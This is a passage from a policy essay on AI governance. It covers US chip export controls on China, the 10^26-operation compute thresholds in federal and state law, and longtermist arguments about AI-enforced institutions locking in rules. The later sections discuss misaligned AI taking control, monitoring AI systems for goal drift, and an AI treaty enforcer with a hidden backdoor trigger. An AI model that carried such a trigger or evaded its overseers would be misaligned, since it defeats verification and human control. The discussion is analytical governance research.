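Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is most likely. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of White House advisers to keep the United States from committing to either.

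The value of a 12-fold lead in 2027 depends on what AI can do by then. Anthropic and others who want strict controls think AI may soon be able to design its own successors, and that whoever builds such a system first could gain a decisive lead. If progress is more gradual, who is ahead in 2030 and beyond matters more.

### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the new rule, which it said disrupts the global chip supply chain. Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, also expect a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up China's move to domestic chips.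 But one concedes that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time".

An ICLE policy brief quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel's prediction that export restrictions will help China win in the long term, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Belgium's machine-makers are a good precedent for this argument, since they grew under Britain's export ban and lost ground when Britain relaxed it.

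Supporters of controls reply that Huawei makes too few chips for this to matter soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast that Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if China could buy the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip.

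When the United States allowed H20 chip sales to China again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. It is therefore probably set on self-reliance whatever the United States does, although past American export controls may have helped to persuade it.

Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. Suppose Chinese chip production would grow fast because of strict controls and slowly under the rental deal. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would have given a larger lead in 2027. For Huang to be right, the rental deal would also have to bring large benefits after 2030, or China's dependence would have to give the United States real leverage before then.

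The dispute is also partly about which products to control. ICLE notes that some people who doubt the value of chip controls want stricter controls on chipmaking equipment, which would slow Chinese production directly. One bill before Congress would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced that Chinese chipmakers can still buy.

### The number 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to inform the government about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and to share the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold, 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both figures were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department replaced them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his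 second term.

| Text | Training threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment and testing | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Safety plans and audits | Vetoed |
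| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26 | Licence to export a closed model's weights | Repealed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Published safety policies and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The American texts are a clear case of copying. Nothing in the science of AI makes models dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations, and SB 53 repeats the quoted phrase from Biden's order word for word. Almost two years after the federal government dropped the template, it remains in force in states whose governments chose to keep it. It may not last there, since in December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

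The EU's lower threshold did not come from the American order. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the strongest public model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Unlike the American threshold, the European one only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risks, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds or change the threshold without a new law. In California, officials must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

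In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His statement about the number of operations means that some of the strongest models in the world are not "frontier models" under California law.

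The computer thresholds of the 1990s caught more and more harmless sales. AI thresholds fail in the opposite way, because training has become so efficient that the leading models they were written to cover can stay under them. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, one that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would take about 4 × 10^23 now. The EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, would cover the same capability for only about 15 months longer.

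California's law still has some use. It covers any company that has trained even one model above its training threshold, and it requires those with revenue above $500 million to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislators also tried to close one way around the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Another advantage of a training threshold is that developers can usually tell in advance whether a run will cross it. But outsiders evidently can't count a company's computing operations well, so regulators have to rely on the companies' own figures.

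### Agencies and inspectors on older models

Some people want institutions that do not depend on a single number. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published two months later by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compared several older institutions that could serve as models, including the scientific panel on climate change and CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. Governments have made the most progress on a scientific panel, the option that restrains them least. The UN General Assembly created one with 40 members in August 2025.

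The IAEA comparison works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can count chips much as they account for uranium, and few factories make them. A model's weights are a file, and copying it leaves nothing missing for inspectors to detect. The IAEA also began work when three countries had the bomb and two of them wanted to stop others from getting it. The United States and China have no comparable shared interest in keeping AI from third countries, partly because Chinese companies publish their best models' weights.

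In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators on site, much as American nuclear plants host resident inspectors. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

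David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. But safety advocates thought an earlier bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker than the main bill already under discussion, The Next Web reported, because the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. According to Rhodium, the domestic plan also relies on the chip controls working, because if advanced AI is as powerful and dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can risk slowing its own laboratories only if China slows too.

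### What survived a change of government

| Element from the Biden years | In law in December 2026? | Does it still change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licences for China (2022) | Yes, after some loosening | Yes, despite large-scale smuggling |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips (2025) | Yes | Probably |
| Country quotas for chips (2025) | No | They never took effect |
| Control on exporting model weights (2025) | No | It was never enforced |
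| Reports on training runs (2023) | No | No, but state laws copied the threshold |

The chip controls have lasted in both senses. Each new round has targeted a way around the last one, a sign that people still want what the rules forbid. Both main American parties see China as a rival, and the burden fell mostly on foreigners, which gave the controls an advantage the reporting order lacked. The quotas burdened friendly countries and American sellers, whose protests helped end them. Neither outcome had much to do with how early the rules came.

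Even the durable part rests on regulations that a president can rewrite, as the loosening of January 2026 showed. Congress may make some of it harder to undo. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

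## Whether advanced AI could make early rules permanent

Some longtermists, who think today's decisions should give great weight to the distant future, believe advanced AI could make rules last far longer than the chip controls are likely to. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by AI could spend millions, perhaps trillions, of years pursuing almost any goal its founders gave it.

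They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue only that such an institution would be feasible, and mostly leave open whether anyone will build one.

### Why past orders ended

Finnveden and colleagues expect advanced AI to weaken four threats that have brought down past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems, unlike human leaders, don't age. Once people had invented everything important, no new technology could upset the order. Coups usually need soldiers or officials who join in or stand aside, and a regime could replace them with AI systems that would do neither.

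The death of leaders may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2025) compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves wildly for a while, but that doesn't mean it will never settle. The comparison is fair, though it can't show that there is a stable state for history to reach.

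### How lock-in would work

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in if people had notable reason to be uncertain about its long-run outcome before a certain moment, and far fewer outcomes are likely after it. Human extinction is one example. A locked-in feature can still change. If one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but many other futures would no longer be likely. MacAskill points out that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence.

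Their argument has five steps:

1. The founders store their goal in detail. A written text leaves gaps, but an AI system could learn what the founders meant and answer questions about new cases.
2. The institution keeps many copies and corrects errors in them.
3. It builds AI systems that pursue the goal, which requires a solution to the problem of aligning AI with its makers' intentions.
4. It checks those systems for drift. It can restart an original copy and ask for its judgement, reset working systems to a tested state, and have systems supervise one another.
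5. It uses them to stop anyone who might overthrow it.

Storage is the easiest step. When *AGI and Lock-In* first appeared in 2022, Finnveden estimated in the comments that one bit in ordinary computer memory has about a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. If a computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets each group to the majority value once a day, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of surviving that long unchanged. Keeping such a set in five places would also protect against fires and earthquakes.

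These figures assume that copies fail independently, but a war or a sabotaged software update could destroy them all at once. If the chance of that were one in a million each year, the institution would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. Permanence therefore depends much more on controlling people than on storing data.

Using AI to watch everyone closely would be expensive. In 2022, renting chips that could roughly match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the guards would cost less than 1% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of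 mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and enforcement solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. Nobody yet knows how to align such powerful AI reliably. If this problem remains unsolved, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary politics. They are most confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to.

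### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill sets three conditions for an event this century to matter in the very long run: it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably make the future better or worse. Close referendums meet the first condition but probably not the second, because their effects halve about every 50 years. At that rate, only about a millionth of the original effect would remain after 1,000 years.

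An AI-enforced constitution might meet the second condition. A government would train an AI to enforce the constitution and make every military and police robot obey it. If a dispute arose, officials could restart the original AI. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way.

Other developments could protect such rules from disruption. One country might become so powerful that it had no competitors left, or defence might become permanently easier than attack, so that even rivals could keep whatever they held at the start. Space settlement could have this effect if whoever first claimed or bought a star system could always defend it. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AGI, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only as much energy as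 the Sun emits in minutes or hours. But attackers eventually overcame the defensive advantages of castles and trenches, so defence would stay dominant only if attackers ran out of new ideas.

Rulers wouldn't need all these tools at the start. They might secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if their risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the risk stays at 10% per term, the rulers have only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, and they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each term, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

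MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal chances. A fall of a third could mean that events this century shift the odds to about 79 to 21, either way. It could also mean a one-in-three chance that this century decides the outcome, with the odds otherwise staying even.

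This number is MacAskill's judgement, not derived from data, and it depends heavily on AI progressing rapidly. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of his essay, he puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will begin within ten years at over one in three.

### If the capacity spreads first

In the strongest version of the argument, most of the world's military and economic powers agree to set up the institution and arm it. The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that this assumes something close to world peace.

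A single winner might not need such an agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI then improved very quickly, for long enough, and without much help from outsiders. They think a private company is less likely to do this than a government, because the company's own government could take it over. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless the leader shared its AI.

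In this scenario, the leader's rules last because the leader stops others from gaining the capacity. The usual argument for early rules instead assumes that many actors will gain the capacity and that the rules will still bind them.

Much then depends on the size of the lead. AI leaders have recently been only months ahead, which is probably too little for anyone to dominate the world at today's pace. But if AI compressed ten years of research into one, a three-month lead could equal two and a half years of current progress.

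If several powers got AGI before anyone had entrenched a rule, each could entrench its own constitution at home, but that constitution would last only as long as the country could defend itself. A rule shared by all of them would need a lasting balance of power or a treaty that each side could trust.

Competition would also make permanence harder to maintain. Trammell, a commenter on *AGI and Lock-In*, asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so much protection. That addresses the storage problem, but a country that refused new technology or ideas for fear of drift could still fall behind.

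### Cases the founders did not foresee

An AI interpreter could fix a weakness in today's rules. California's law defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which some of the strongest models no longer reach. An AI applying the drafters' aim of covering the most capable models could lower that threshold as training became more efficient.

New evidence that undermined the founders' own beliefs would be harder to handle. The planners of 1946 thought they could make nuclear fuel useless for bombs. A faithful copy of them would presumably drop the idea after seeing the evidence against it, but an institution that feared drift would have to decide whether the copy had learned something or changed its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the evidence to several fresh copies in different orders, and letting less-informed copies question better-informed ones. If the copies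 still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject from then on.

In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, Wei Dai objected that an argument might exploit a flaw in reasoning shared by every copy of an AI system. Finnveden broadly agreed, and said an institution could guard against this by keeping all its AI systems away from anything that looked like philosophy, though he thought this seemed a bad idea. Wei Dai also argued that how much value lock-in would sacrifice matters more than whether it is feasible, because the only workable method might lose 99% of the future's potential value. These are good reasons not to build such an institution, but weaker reasons to expect it to collapse, because an institution can last a very long time even if it is wrong.

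In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that advanced AI would make early rules stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations don't die of old age but still change their values, and that software "rots" even though it can be copied forever. Finnveden and colleagues propose resets and supervision to prevent this decay, but nobody has tested whether those methods would work on an AGI for even a decade.

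### Whether rivals could trust an AI enforcer

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, gives a reason to make some binding deals early. Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources, while the loser gets one unit. If each country values a tenfold gain equally at any level of wealth, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give it 5,000.

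Both countries would prefer the equal split until one side's chance of winning passed about 92%. An early deal is attractive in this example because nobody knows who will win, which was not true of the atomic bomb in 1946.

The deal still has to hold after one side becomes able to win by breaking it. Each country could put its forces under AI systems that would punish any violation, including violations by that country. Or the two countries could jointly build an armed enforcer that neither controlled. But both countries would need to know what these systems would do in situations that had never arisen.

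An AI's goals are harder to check than a stock of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors would verify largely by tracking AI chips and their use. A country might build an AI enforcer that obeyed the treaty until it received the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. The enforcer could easily recognise the factors by multiplying them, but inspectors who didn't know them couldn't test how it would respond.

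Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings might reveal such a trigger, and building the AI jointly would make it harder to plant, but neither would reveal a secret robot army elsewhere. Moorhouse is unsure whether a deal of this kind could be enforced but is "more hopeful than not". Moorhouse is more sceptical about space, and agreed in a *Better Futures* discussion thread that people shouldn't expect binding international treaties to hold.

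### Whether rulers would want permanence

MacAskill expects some rulers to seek permanent power, because power makes almost any goal easier to pursue. He cites the thirteenth-century crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Rulers who expected to live much longer would also have a selfish reason to entrench themselves. They could introduce surveillance to prevent biological attacks and later use it to protect their position.

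But wanting to keep power is different from wanting a permanent rule, because founders lose power when they can't repeal a rule. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. Rivals making a bargain are the most likely exception, because each might give up the freedom to change its mind so that the others believe its promise.

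Past constitutions have generally relied on incentives. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by Andy Hall, describes how England limited its kings after 1688. Parliament could threaten to remove a king, but it also funded the state, so both sides gained by keeping the settlement. AI could keep enforcing a rule even after everyone had lost their reasons for obeying it.

### Durable rules that people can still change

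In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said he doesn't want to make today's best guesses permanent, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. As an alternative, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists every source of change except those its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, its AI guards would put down a coup but obey an election result.

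Such a rule can still be changed only if people can use the procedure for changing it even when those the rule favours object. The enforcer must accept the result, even if voters decide to weaken the enforcer or shut it down. People must also be free to discuss alternatives, which they couldn't do if the institution had banned philosophy to prevent drift.

Those in power must not be able to manufacture a majority either. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a country could win votes by rapidly creating digital citizens, so they favour fixed voting weights for each country. Rulers might also design new citizens to approve of their rule, in which case elections would still be held but could no longer change anything.

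MacAskill and Hadshar also want any multinational AGI project to start under explicitly temporary rules, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Moorhouse warns that each side may then race to be stronger by the time the rules are renegotiated. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a one-month convention could write a constitution that would last one year, and that its members could then decide how much more time they needed. A commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of increasingly long-lasting constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. To prevent this, people would have to be as free to refuse each renewal as they were to refuse the first constitution.
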